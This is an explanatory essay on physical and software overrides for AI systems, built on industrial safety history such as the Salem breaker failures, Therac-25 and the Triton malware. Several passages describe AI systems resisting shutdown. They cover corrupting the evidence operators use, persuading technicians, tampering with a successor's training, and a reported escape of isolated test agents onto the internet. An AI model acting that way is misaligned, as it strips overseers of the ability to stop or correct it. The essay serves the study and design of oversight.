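# Physical and software overrides for AI systems and how well they resist tampering

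## What is an override, and what makes it physical or software?

An override is any means by which people, or a separate device, stop or limit a system regardless of what the system is doing. A familiar example is the red button on a factory machine. Pressing it opens a circuit and cuts power to the motor, whatever program the machine's controller is running. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a robot. Typing "stop" to an agent only adds a word to the text the model is processing, so the agent halts only if the model responds by ceasing to act.

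Lawmakers have started to ask for overrides. The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The words "button" and "switch" don't specify the mechanism that stops the system. Deciding what that mechanism should be is most of the difficulty when a system can write code, send messages and start other programs.

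The meaning of "override" varies. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, uses "off-switch" for a mechanism that shuts a system down and "override protocol" for a procedure that replaces a harmful system or its output with a safe one. In the wider sense, "override" covers both, as well as limits that stop short of a full shutdown, such as blocking an agent's network access.

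Machinery engineers have the most exact account of what such a device must do. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action must start the stop, which must override every other function in every operating mode and stay in force until someone resets it by hand. Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. An emergency stop supplements other safeguards and may not replace them, and the standard does not cover machines on which it would not reduce the risk. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) point out in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that industrial kill switches all place the ability to halt a process in its surroundings rather than in the process itself.

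### The parts of a stop path

The stop path is everything between the decision to stop and its effect. It has three parts: a trigger that registers the decision, a channel that carries the signal, and a final element that does the stopping. ISO divides emergency-stop equipment in much the same way, into input, processing and output elements. On the factory machine, the trigger is the button, the channel is the wire and relays, and the final element is the switch that cuts power to the motor. When someone types "stop" to an agent, the trigger is the chat message, the channel is the software that passes it on, and the final element is the model's own response.

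Each part may be physical or software, and many switches that people call physical are mixtures. A chemical plant's automatic shutdown has sensors and steel valves, with a programmed controller between them. An operator who cuts a server's power remotely clicks on a screen to open a physical circuit. A robot's shutdown button may be a physical button that only sends a signal to a program. The parts work in series, so the stop fails if any one of them fails. A circuit breaker triggered by software is therefore no harder to defeat than that software.

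The final element of a software stop can be in the model or in the harness, and the two kinds of stop have very different weaknesses. As Perez points out, a model that tries to send an email only produces a request to send it, and an ordinary program does the sending. That program is the harness, which runs the agent, passes it messages and carries out its tool calls. A stop can address the model, which amounts to asking it to stop. Or it can act on the harness and its permissions by ending the process, revoking a credential or closing a connection, which takes effect whatever the model produces next.

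Lee and colleagues built a benchmark for overrides that work by asking the model to stop. They place text on web pages and test whether it halts an agent that is carrying out a harmful task. The method can fail because the text never reaches the agent (a failure of delivery) or because the agent reads it and carries on (a failure of compliance). Every test run puts the text on the second page, which holds delivery fixed, so the halt rates measure only compliance and set an upper limit on how often the method would work overall. (If a signal reached nine agents in ten and eight in ten of those complied, it would stop 72 per cent.) They call this an external kill switch because it acts without access to the model or the software that serves it. It still depends on the model, since the text arrives through the agent's ordinary input and works only if the model complies.

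The decision to use an override is not part of its path. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, by Perez's account, without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

### Channels and defaults

In-band control uses the same channel or software as the system it controls, while out-of-band control uses a separate one. *Out of band*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, similarly describes information sent "through a separate communications channel". NIST's catalogue of security measures includes a control on out-of-band channels. The version in CSF Tools' *SC-37* gives examples such as local access that does not pass through a network, and network paths physically separate from those in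 everyday use. The control is in none of the catalogue's baselines, the standard sets of measures an organisation starts from, so organisations don't adopt it by default.

Data centres already have separate channels for controlling servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for controls on AI chips, describes the networks in a current rack of Nvidia processors. One links the racks for joint computation, and another carries internet and storage traffic. A third, the management network, is out-of-band, meaning separate from the networks that carry ordinary traffic. It connects to baseboard management controllers, small separate computers inside the servers that can monitor the servers and switch them on or off remotely.

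An out-of-band channel is safe from a compromise of the in-band channel only if the two share nothing important. The NIST control, as reprinted in Open Security Architecture's *SC-37 Out-of-band Channels*, leaves out this condition and states that a compromise of the in-band channel will not affect the out-of-band one. If one administrator's password opens both channels, or one power supply feeds both, a single event can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event defeats several safeguards meant to be independent.

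The effect of losing the signal matters as much as the route the signal takes. In a fail-safe design, loss of power or signal leads to the safe state, so a cut wire stops the machine. A dead-man's switch goes further by stopping the system unless permission to run keeps being renewed. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues for building one into AI chips because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A chip that stops without a fresh licence needs no such signal. However, if each permission lasts a day, the chip can keep running for up to a day after someone decides to stop it. Shorter permissions reduce this delay, but a network fault can then halt legitimate work.

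Turning a system off does not always put it in a safe state. An abrupt halt in a chemical plant can release the material the halt was supposed to contain. Song and colleagues note that a system in the middle of a critical task, such as driving, has to hand the task over to something else when it shuts down.

### Three senses of tamper protection

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has altered it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to the alteration, for instance by erasing its keys. *Physical Security*, AMD's guide to the US standard for cryptographic devices, describes the response as immediately erasing the unprotected secrets inside.

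Which of these is enough depends largely on whether anyone will inspect the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours tamper evidence where inspectors can visit and some delay in catching misuse is tolerable. Tamper-evident enclosures are probably quicker to build, since they need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is less confident in seals and cameras, because inspections can only be so thorough and features that block tampering outright would reduce the need to trust everyone with physical access to the hardware. Neither approach is available ready-made for AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists fitting protective casings to AI hardware as an unsolved problem, partly because a lot of heat and data has to pass through the casing.

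### Four kinds of override

Overrides proposed or in use for AI systems fall into four kinds. One is the interlock, a device that prevents a hazardous action unless a stated condition holds, such as a guard door being closed. Unlike the emergency stop that usually accompanies it, an interlock needs no human decision at the moment of danger.

| Kind | What it acts on | Who operates it | How fast it works |
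|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlocks and emergency stops | The energy or motion of a machine | A sensor, or anyone within reach of the button | At once, or after a controlled slowdown |
| Out-of-band shutdown | Power, network or servers | Data-centre staff, a cloud operator or a utility | Seconds to minutes after someone acts |
| Controls built into AI chips | The processors | Whoever grants permission to run, such as a regulator | When the current permission runs out; about a day in Petrie's main design |
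| Software stop commands | The model or its harness | A user, the deploying company or the model's provider | At the agent's next step if it complies; almost at once if the harness ends the process |

Cutting power to servers and locking chips are both compute-level controls, which act on the processors an AI system runs on rather than on the model. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into chips or servers to verify or limit how people use them.

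These options differ widely in how ready they are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the means by which governments could monitor or restrict AI computing. Controls at the level of the data centre received the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdles. Hardware-enabled mechanisms and software that monitors or restricts workloads both received the lowest grade, which is for interventions without a working prototype. The paper adds that the software may be easier to subvert than other methods. Its low grade applies to tools for enforcing rules across whole data centres, not to software that ends a single agent's process, which has existed for a long time.

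### Three questions about any stop

Against a system that may act to keep running, the worth of an override depends on three questions.

*Does the stop need the system's cooperation?* A typed command does. Ending the harness's process does not, and neither does opening a breaker.

*Can the system alter or influence any part of the stop path?* The recitals of the EU's AI Act call for constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", which covers alteration. Influence is broader, because a stop path usually starts with a person reading evidence. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence behind a decision to stop. If the operator believes a false report, the stop path can fail even when all its wiring is sound. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes the question of how a project can protect its own researchers from manipulation by a misaligned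 system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Overrides differ in whether they reach everywhere the activity runs. For machinery, this reach can be marked on a plan. ISO calls it the span of control, meaning the predetermined section of machinery that a stop device controls. An AI agent's activity has no fixed boundary like this, because the model, the harness and the services it uses may run on different firms' computers. Barnett and colleagues expect that if powerful models spread widely enough, controlling them could become impossible.

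An override can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. Cutting the power to a rack by hand does not require the agent's cooperation, and software cannot alter it, but it achieves little if a copy of the agent is running in another building.

### Two opponents

An override may have to resist an AI system, which acts through software and the people it deals with, or a human owner, who has physical access to the hardware and the tools to open it. Much of the literature moves between these two opponents without marking the change. Petrie's paper, for example, lists loss of control and power-seeking AI among its reasons for an off-switch, yet its threat actors are all human. They are a well-funded group, such as a clandestine billion-dollar project trying to unlock chips at scale, and, in the harder version, a state with physical access to the chips.

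Other works do count the AI itself as a threat actor. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden sabotage of AI models, lists misaligned agents alongside human groups such as terrorist organisations, and gives the example of an agent that tampers with its successor's training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats a misaligned system as a form of insider threat and handles sabotage by states separately. Song and colleagues describe off-switches as a conventional method and leave systems that actively resist shutdown to another part of their agenda. Such systems are no longer hypothetical. Perez recounts that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and got out onto the open internet.

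Defences against an AI system's owner often do nothing against the AI itself, and vice versa. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone drills into it does not stop a program running on the chip inside, because the program never touches the casing. A manual circuit breaker in the owner's basement can stop the AI, but it does not constrain the owner, who can choose not to use it. A chip that needs outside permission to run does constrain the owner, but it helps against an AI only if the people who grant permission decide to withhold it and the AI cannot reach the keys used to grant it.

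The two opponents can also work together. An AI can act physically through a technician it persuades, and an owner who profits from a system may want it to keep running. Most of these terms come from industrial safety engineering, which developed without either opponent in mind and dealt with machines like the train in Perez's comparison, which resists a stop only by its momentum.

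## How do industrial safety systems keep a stop independent of the machine?

A stop is independent of a machine if it works even when the machine's controller has crashed or is issuing the wrong commands. Engineers give the stop its own button or sensor, its own wiring and its own final element (the device that physically carries out the stop), and they keep the controller out of the path between them. The simplest version is the hardwired emergency stop, in which the whole path is electrical.

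### An emergency stop, step by step

A typical stop circuit has a button with two contacts, a safety relay, and two contactors (heavy electrically operated switches) wired in series in the motor's power supply.

1. While the machine runs, current flows through both closed contacts in the button and keeps the relay energised. The relay feeds the coils of the two contactors, which hold them closed against springs.
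2. Someone presses the button. The plunger forces both contacts open, and a mechanical latch keeps it down.
3. The relay loses its signal and releases. The coils lose current, the springs open the contactors, and the motor loses power.
4. The relay compares its two input channels and checks that both contactors have opened. If one contact or one contactor has stuck, the other still stops the motor, and the relay blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.
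5. To run again, someone unlatches the button, resets the relay and gives a separate start command.

The machine's controller may receive a signal that a stop has happened, but it plays no part in the stop. The circuit is also fail-safe.

On many newer machines, a safety controller, a computer built and certified for the task, replaces the relay. Ding, Cui and colleagues cite a reference design of this kind from their employer, Siemens, in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The controller reads the button, and two contactors still cut the power. Together, the controller and its input and output modules have five dangerous failures per billion hours of running, or about one every 23,000 years.

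The ISO standard also covers what happens after someone presses the button. No start command may restart the stopped operations, and releasing the button must not itself start the machine. The stop must leave other protective functions working, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Sometimes it must also leave equipment powered. An electromagnetic chuck grips a workpiece only while current flows, so cutting all power could release a spinning piece of steel.

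### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Designers choose from three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, summarises them. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. The main power cut-off in a data centre is a stop of this kind. A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop halts the machine under control and leaves the power on. Emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1, but the 2016 edition allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and a monitor confirms that the machine is standing still.

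The categories differ in how much they rely on the machine. Category 0 does not rely on it at all. Category 1 relies on the drive to brake properly, but only briefly, and a timer can cut the power at the end whether or not the braking worked. Category 2 relies on the machine for as long as the stop lasts.

Cutting the power to a walking robot can itself be dangerous, because a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding and colleagues built a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a commercial humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side, an emergency stop button and a certified safety controller. The cell has no contactors to cut the power. Instead, the controller sends a stop message by radio, and the robot's own balancing software has to bring it to a standing halt. The robot is also meant to stand still if the radio link fails.

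Ding and colleagues used established methods to assess everything up to the point where the stop message leaves the controller. They could not rate the robot's response, because its onboard computer is not safety-rated hardware and no machinery standard covers how a legged robot stops. They therefore do not claim certification for the complete path. The robot's own software has to carry out the stop, just as an AI agent's software does when someone types "stop".

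### Safe torque off

Most modern machines control their motors through a drive, which converts direct current into timed pulses that turn the motor and set its speed. Safe torque off stops the motor by blocking the pulses, without disconnecting the supply. In the version described in SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept*, pressing the emergency stop makes an external safety relay remove a 24-volt signal from the drive, and a two-channel circuit inside the drive then keeps pulses from reaching the power output. A broken signal wire has the same effect. The manufacturer's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equate safe torque off with category 0, and a variant called safe stop 1 with category 1.

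Safe torque off only prevents the motor from driving anything. According to Schneider Electric's product documentation, the motor coasts down without braking, a vertical axis may need a separate brake to hold its load, and mains voltage is still present in the drive. An electrician who opened the drive could therefore still get a shock.

Independence is also harder to check with safe torque off than with contactors. Anyone can follow the wires from a button to a contactor, but safe torque off sits in the same casing as the electronics it overrides, so a buyer has to rely on a certificate that the blocking circuit bypasses the part that sets the speed.

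*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) calls disconnecting the motor's energy the simplest way to protect someone reaching into a machine, but adds that this is often impossible. Clearing a fault, setting up a job and test running can all require the machine to move, so drives offer limits as well as stops, such as a safely limited speed.

### Trapped keys: the FLARE interlock

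A trapped-key interlock enforces the order of steps with a key that can be in only one place at a time. The key comes out of the power switch only when the switch is off. The same key opens the door to the dangerous area, and the door's lock holds it for as long as the door is open. Nobody can turn the power on while the door is open, because the switch needs that key.

The Facility for Laboratory Reconnection Experiments (FLARE) at Princeton uses this method. Physicists there study how magnetic field lines in a plasma break and rejoin. The machine runs on capacitor banks, most of them rated for 20,000 volts. When complete, the banks will hold 6.3 megajoules, about the energy of 1.5 kilograms of TNT. *The FLARE Facility* (Ji, Yoo et al., 2026) describes an interlock that releases the access keys only after it has locked out the hazardous energy. Before anyone can re-energise the machine,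 staff must search the room and account for everyone. Several people can go in at once, each with their own key, so one person leaving does not clear the room for the rest.

Some interlock systems have a spare key behind glass for emergencies. FLARE's designers left it out so that nobody could bypass the sequence, on purpose or by mistake. They could do this safely because people can get out without a key, by pressing a button beside each locked door. Leaving takes one or two seconds, and the laboratory's limit is thirty. The emergency stop buttons have redundant contacts and are labeled "FLARE E-STOP" so that nobody confuses them with another system's buttons.

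Capacitors can stay charged after the mains are cut, so cutting the mains alone would not make the room safe. When the power fails or someone breaches the interlock, the high-voltage relays move to a disarmed state and then to a grounded one. If the interlock loses communication with its remote parts, it switches off its outputs and raises an alarm.

FLARE's interlock combines physical keys with programmed logic. Ji and colleagues report that the logic was developed in EPICS, a software framework for scientific facilities that the experiment's ordinary control system also uses. An assessor would have to ask whether one software fault could affect both systems. The keys limit the damage such a fault could do, because software cannot put a key back in a switch.

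### Safety instrumented systems

In a chemical plant, pressure or temperature may rise dangerously without anyone noticing, so the stop has to work without a person. A safety instrumented system uses sensors, a logic unit and final elements to bring the process to a safe state. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions built from electrical and programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries.

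An ordinary control system might hold a tank at a set level by adjusting an inlet valve. If the level sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank, and a safety system that read the same sensor would not detect the overfilling. The safety system therefore has its own sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve, which a spring closes if the air or power supply fails. Under IEC 61511, the two systems may not share a device whose failure would both upset the process and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable.

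The order of the steps matters too. Perez classes the shutdown of a process plant as sequenced, unlike the simple stop of an escalator. An operator may have to cut the feed to a reactor first and keep the cooling running long after.

The separate sensor is perhaps the hardest part of this arrangement to reproduce for AI, because people often judge an agent by logs and reports it helped create.

### Safety integrity levels

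IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how likely they are to fail. It uses one scale for functions that are needed once a year or less, such as most process shutdowns, and another for functions that are needed more often or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per million hours, in frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
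| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected, meaning that they would prevent the stop and give no sign of it until someone tests the function or needs it. Suppose that one channel (a sensor, its logic and a valve) suffers such failures at a rate λ of 2 per million hours, and that engineers test it once a year, so that the interval T is 8,760 hours. Just after a test the channel works. The probability that it has failed then grows steadily, reaching λT, or 0.0175, just before the next test. Its average over the year is half of that:

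λT/2 = (0.000002 × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.0088

The channel would fail about one time in 114, which is in the SIL 2 range.

A second, identical channel can be added so that either one can stop the process alone. If their faults were completely independent, the probability that both had failed at time *t* would be (λ*t*)², which averages to (λT)²/3 over the year, or about 0.0001. This would be 86 times lower than the risk with one channel.

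In practice there are also common-cause failures, from a flood, a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers write β for their share of all failures. With β at 10 per cent, the formula becomes:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096

The first term covers separate faults that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared causes, which make up about nine tenths of the total. The real improvement is a factor of nine, which puts the pair just inside the SIL 3 range. The standard also sets design and testing requirements that apply whatever the failure rate.

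A third identical channel, exposed to the same shared causes, would lower the result only to about 0.00088. More copies can't lower it further, because they don't reduce the second term. Halving β while keeping two channels lowers the result to about 0.00053. Independence therefore matters more than duplication, and designers who want a much better stop look for a second channel that differs from the first in maker, working principle or maintenance.

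The weak point of the calculation is β. Ding and colleagues use a conservative 10 per cent for duplicated emergency-stop parts that score at least 65 points on a checklist of measures against common-cause failures. This figure is a judgement about the design, and few plants run long enough to check it against their own failures.

### Salem, February 1983

The Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey had a duplicated stop that failed twice in four days. Electric power holds a reactor's control rods above the core. At Salem, this power passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and shut down the reactor, which is called a trip or scram.

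On 22 February 1983, while the reactor was starting up at 20 per cent power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) event analysis *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Investigators concentrated on the manual trip and missed that the breakers had failed. On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, the same signal came and both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand.

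Both events were caused by a stuck latch in the undervoltage attachment, a device that opens the breaker when the device loses power. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the sticking to wear from improper maintenance. The automatic signal went only to this device. The manual switch also energised a second device in each breaker, the shunt trip, which opens the breaker when it receives power, and the shunt trip worked. Of the two, the undervoltage attachment was the fail-safe device, because losing power should trigger it. A fail-safe design protects against a lost signal, but not against a jam in the part that has to move.

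The agency's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on the day of the second failure, lists earlier cases in which one breaker of a pair had stuck, at Salem itself and at four other plants. Each case looked like a single fault that the other breaker had covered, but it was also evidence of a cause that both breakers shared. Westinghouse, which made the breakers, had already recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication in 1974.

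In the risk model behind the NRC analysis, the first breaker normally has a 0.0015 probability of failing on demand. Once it has failed, the second has a 0.19 probability of failing too. If the breakers were independent, the second figure would also be 0.0015, and both would fail together less than a hundredth as often. With both breakers failed and a one-in-ten chance that operators would not trip the reactor by hand, the estimated probability of core damage was 2.3 in 1,000 for each event.

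The operators served as the diverse channel at Salem, because they read the steam generator level themselves and their switch acted on a device that the automatic signal did not reach. This worked because a 25-second delay was short enough at low power.

### The rules after Salem

In July 1983 the NRC told owners of Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. Its records show that it also required them to test each trip device separately. A test that triggers both at once can pass even if one is stuck.

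A broader rule followed in June 1984. *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (10 CFR 50.62) covers cases in which a reactor should trip but does not. Every pressurised water reactor, the type at Salem, must have equipment that starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and shuts down the turbine. This equipment must be "diverse from the reactor trip system" and independent of it. Boiling water reactors need a diverse way to insert the control rods, a system that can inject a neutron-absorbing solution, and automatic shutdown of the recirculation pumps.

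Only pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must have a complete second system for dropping the rods. Salem is a Westinghouse plant, so the rule did not require one there. The two systems also need to be independent only from the sensor's output onward, so plants can use the same sensors for both. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* argues that the rule came too late, after other measures had already reduced the hazard. This seems right for the fault at Salem, which was repaired directly by connecting the shunt trip, but the rule deals with faults that nobody has found yet.

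The regulator is now rewriting much of its rulebook. In a July 2026 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards calls the failure-to-scram requirements "meaningful regulatory guardrails". The committee adds that they were based on experience with one kind of reactor and reflect its weaknesses, so they may not be enough for new designs with little operating history.

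### Random faults and deliberate ones

The failure figures used in industrial safety describe parts that wear out, stick or burn out at random. Even design mistakes fit these figures poorly, because a programming error like those behind the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s is present from the first day and doesn't develop through wear.

The calculation above describes deliberate attacks less well, because β is the share of failures that affect both channels by chance. An attacker can look for a part that both channels share, such as a power supply, a maintenance laptop or a person. If the attacker can reach that part, the second channel adds no protection. The probability that both channels fail is then the probability that the attack succeeds, and no test record contains that number. The attackers behind Triton, malware discovered in 2017, targeted a petrochemical plant's safety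 controllers themselves.

IEC 61511 has required a security assessment of safety instrumented systems since 2016. The assessment lists vulnerabilities and countermeasures, which engineers can't add to a failure rate. A SIL 3 shutdown should fail less than once in a thousand demands when a pump breaks or a valve sticks, but the rating doesn't estimate how often it would fail against a system trying to prevent its own shutdown.

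## What went wrong when safety functions moved into software?

A programmable controller can replace a cabinet full of relays, and engineers can change what it does without rewiring anything. But a program can contain errors that inspecting the hardware won't reveal, and the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is the standard example of this. If engineers can change the program over a network, intruders may be able to as well, and the Triton attack is the best-known example. Older interlocks have a different weakness, since the people they protect often disable them.

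### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation between June 1985 and January 1987. Some died and others were seriously injured. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so most public knowledge of them comes from documents that Leveson and Turner (1993) assembled in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

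The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target in its way, it hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied more on the software that also ran the machine.

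In Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, an operator twice entered the code for X-rays by mistake and each time corrected it within seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets, and part of the program missed the correction. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine fired with settings that did not match it. The console then displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Operators were used to frequent harmless messages, and in March the operator pressed the key to continue, which gave the patient a second overdose.

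A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a counter with only 256 possible values to decide whether to check the turntable's position. Whenever the counter rolled over to zero, the program skipped the check.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the machine in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. At the University of Chicago, staff had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses more often when new students used it. They traced this to the software only after hearing about the Therac-25. The older machine's good safety record had depended on its interlocks, and AECL reused the software without them. Similarly, at Salem, one working breaker had hidden the failure of another.

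AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, the company modified the switches that sensed the turntable's position. It calculated that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

The eventual fix was mostly hardware. In February 1987 AECL announced a circuit that measures the radiation and shuts off the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safeguard against hardware failures and software errors. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* records a call for ten hardware changes, mostly interlocks.

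Coding errors like those in Tyler and Yakima are an unusual cause of computer-related accidents. Leveson and Turner write that most come from flawed requirements, for example when designers overlook a condition the system will meet. Careful programming does not help if the requirements are wrong. The new circuit also protects against flawed software requirements, because it responds to the radiation itself, whatever the program has calculated. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

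### Triton, 2017

In June and August 2017, intruders used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government attributes Triton to a research institute controlled by the Russian state. In March 2022, the FBI warned that the malware was still a threat.

US prosecutors charged one of the institute's programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, in an indictment unsealed in 2022. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2022), the breach caused the plant's Schneider Electric safety systems to trigger an automatic emergency shutdown. The plant processed sulphur, so disabling its protection could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The prosecutors also allege that Gladkikh and others later tried and failed to break into the computers of a US company with similar refineries.

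The controllers belonged to the Triconex family, in which three processors run the same program and outvote a faulty one. This design protects well against a failed component but much less against someone who can replace the program, because all three processors then run the replacement.

A physical key on the controller determines whether anyone can load a new program. A US government advisory, reprinted in the GCVE vulnerability database, states that the TRITON malware needed access to the safety network and the key in the "PROGRAM" position. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the key was in that position during the attack and that the plant had connected its safety system to its operations network, against standard practice. The plant was therefore not using two safeguards that did not depend on the controller's program, the key lock and network separation.

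The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm whenever the key is in the program position. It also advised plants to remove the key and lock it away, and not to connect laptops from other networks to the safety network without cleaning them first. These measures require no new technology. The key is a strong control only if someone turns it back after each maintenance job, and the alarm helps when people forget to do that.

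The plant shut down safely, so Triton can also be read as a success for fail-safe design. FireEye, the security firm that responded to the attack, found that the controllers stopped the plant when a comparison between their processors failed. But the intruders had exposed themselves through a mistake. If their changes had passed the comparison, the plant could have kept running without protection, and staff might not have found out until an emergency. Engineers would class this as a dangerous undetected failure, though in this case someone would have caused it deliberately.

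### Workers who defeat interlocks

People trying to get their work done are the most common threat to interlocks. German accident insurers first measured the problem in 2004. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) analysed 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, roughly 65 per cent of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that somebody had permanently or temporarily defeated just under 37 per cent of protective devices. Companies' own safety specialists estimated nearly a third. Of the reasons respondents gave, 43 per cent concerned saving time, working under time pressure or raising output.

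Inspectors also completed a detailed questionnaire on each of 202 machines with defeated safeguards. Of these machines, 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the explanation. Apfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many alterations that are easy to see and too few made in software.

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, reports a newer survey from 2020 to 2022, with 839 responses from several industries. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2 per cent of machines, and permanently on 10 per cent. Permanent changes are especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about them.

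The difference between the two results, 37 and 27 per cent, does not establish a fall, because the first is a share of protective devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in many industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the newer figure is 39.6 per cent of machines. Most respondents (57.3 per cent) believed that defeat had become rarer over the past decade, but the figures do not confirm it. Both surveys collected estimates rather than counts, and the second recruited people at safety fairs and through social media, which probably attracted those already concerned about the subject.

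Respondents said people most often defeat safeguards for fault clearance (63.3 per cent), setting up (52.1 per cent) and repair (51.1 per cent). These jobs help explain the motive because they often require someone to watch the machine move at close range, which a closed guard prevents. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise attributes most cases to protection that does not suit the work. People are also less likely to defeat devices that obstruct them less. In the newer survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that workers defeat movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers.

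Half of the respondents (50.7 per cent) recalled a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated. In companies that tolerated the practice, 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Of the companies that tolerated it, 36.8 per cent had had an accident as a result, compared with 17.9 per cent of the others. Tolerance may not fully explain these differences, since small companies tolerate the practice more often and may differ in other ways. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safeguards. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) reports that most people who work on these machines know about the alteration, but few feel at greater risk.

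Even an interlock that software cannot affect may fail because its owner finds it inconvenient and disables it. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to disable an override that keeps interrupting profitable work.

### The case for programmable safety systems

Respondents to the newer German survey most often chose "intelligent safeguards" (72.4 per cent) when asked what would prevent defeat. These include cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect a defeated safeguard, both of which need software. Programmable drives also offer safely limited speed, which removes a reason for defeating a guard.

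Programmable systems can also test themselves. A relay contact that has welded shut may go unnoticed until the next inspection, whereas a safety controller checks its memory, processors and outputs continually. The effect on reliability can be large. The single channel in the earlier calculation had a probability of about 0.0088 of failing when needed. Suppose that self-tests detected 90 per cent of its dangerous failures within seconds and shut the process down:

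(0.1 × 0.000002 × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.00088

This is slightly better than the 0.00096 from adding a second identical channel. The 90 per cent is only an illustration, and the real share depends on the equipment. A controller can easily test its own electronics, but it can only find out whether a valve is stuck by moving it at least part of the way.

Complicated sequences are another reason to use software. Before a large gas burner lights, a safety system has to flush out leftover fuel, confirm that the valves are closed, light a pilot flame, check that it is burning, and only then open the main supply. It also has to respond differently to a lost flame at each stage. Engineers can build this from relays, but the wiring becomes hard to check and to change without mistakes.

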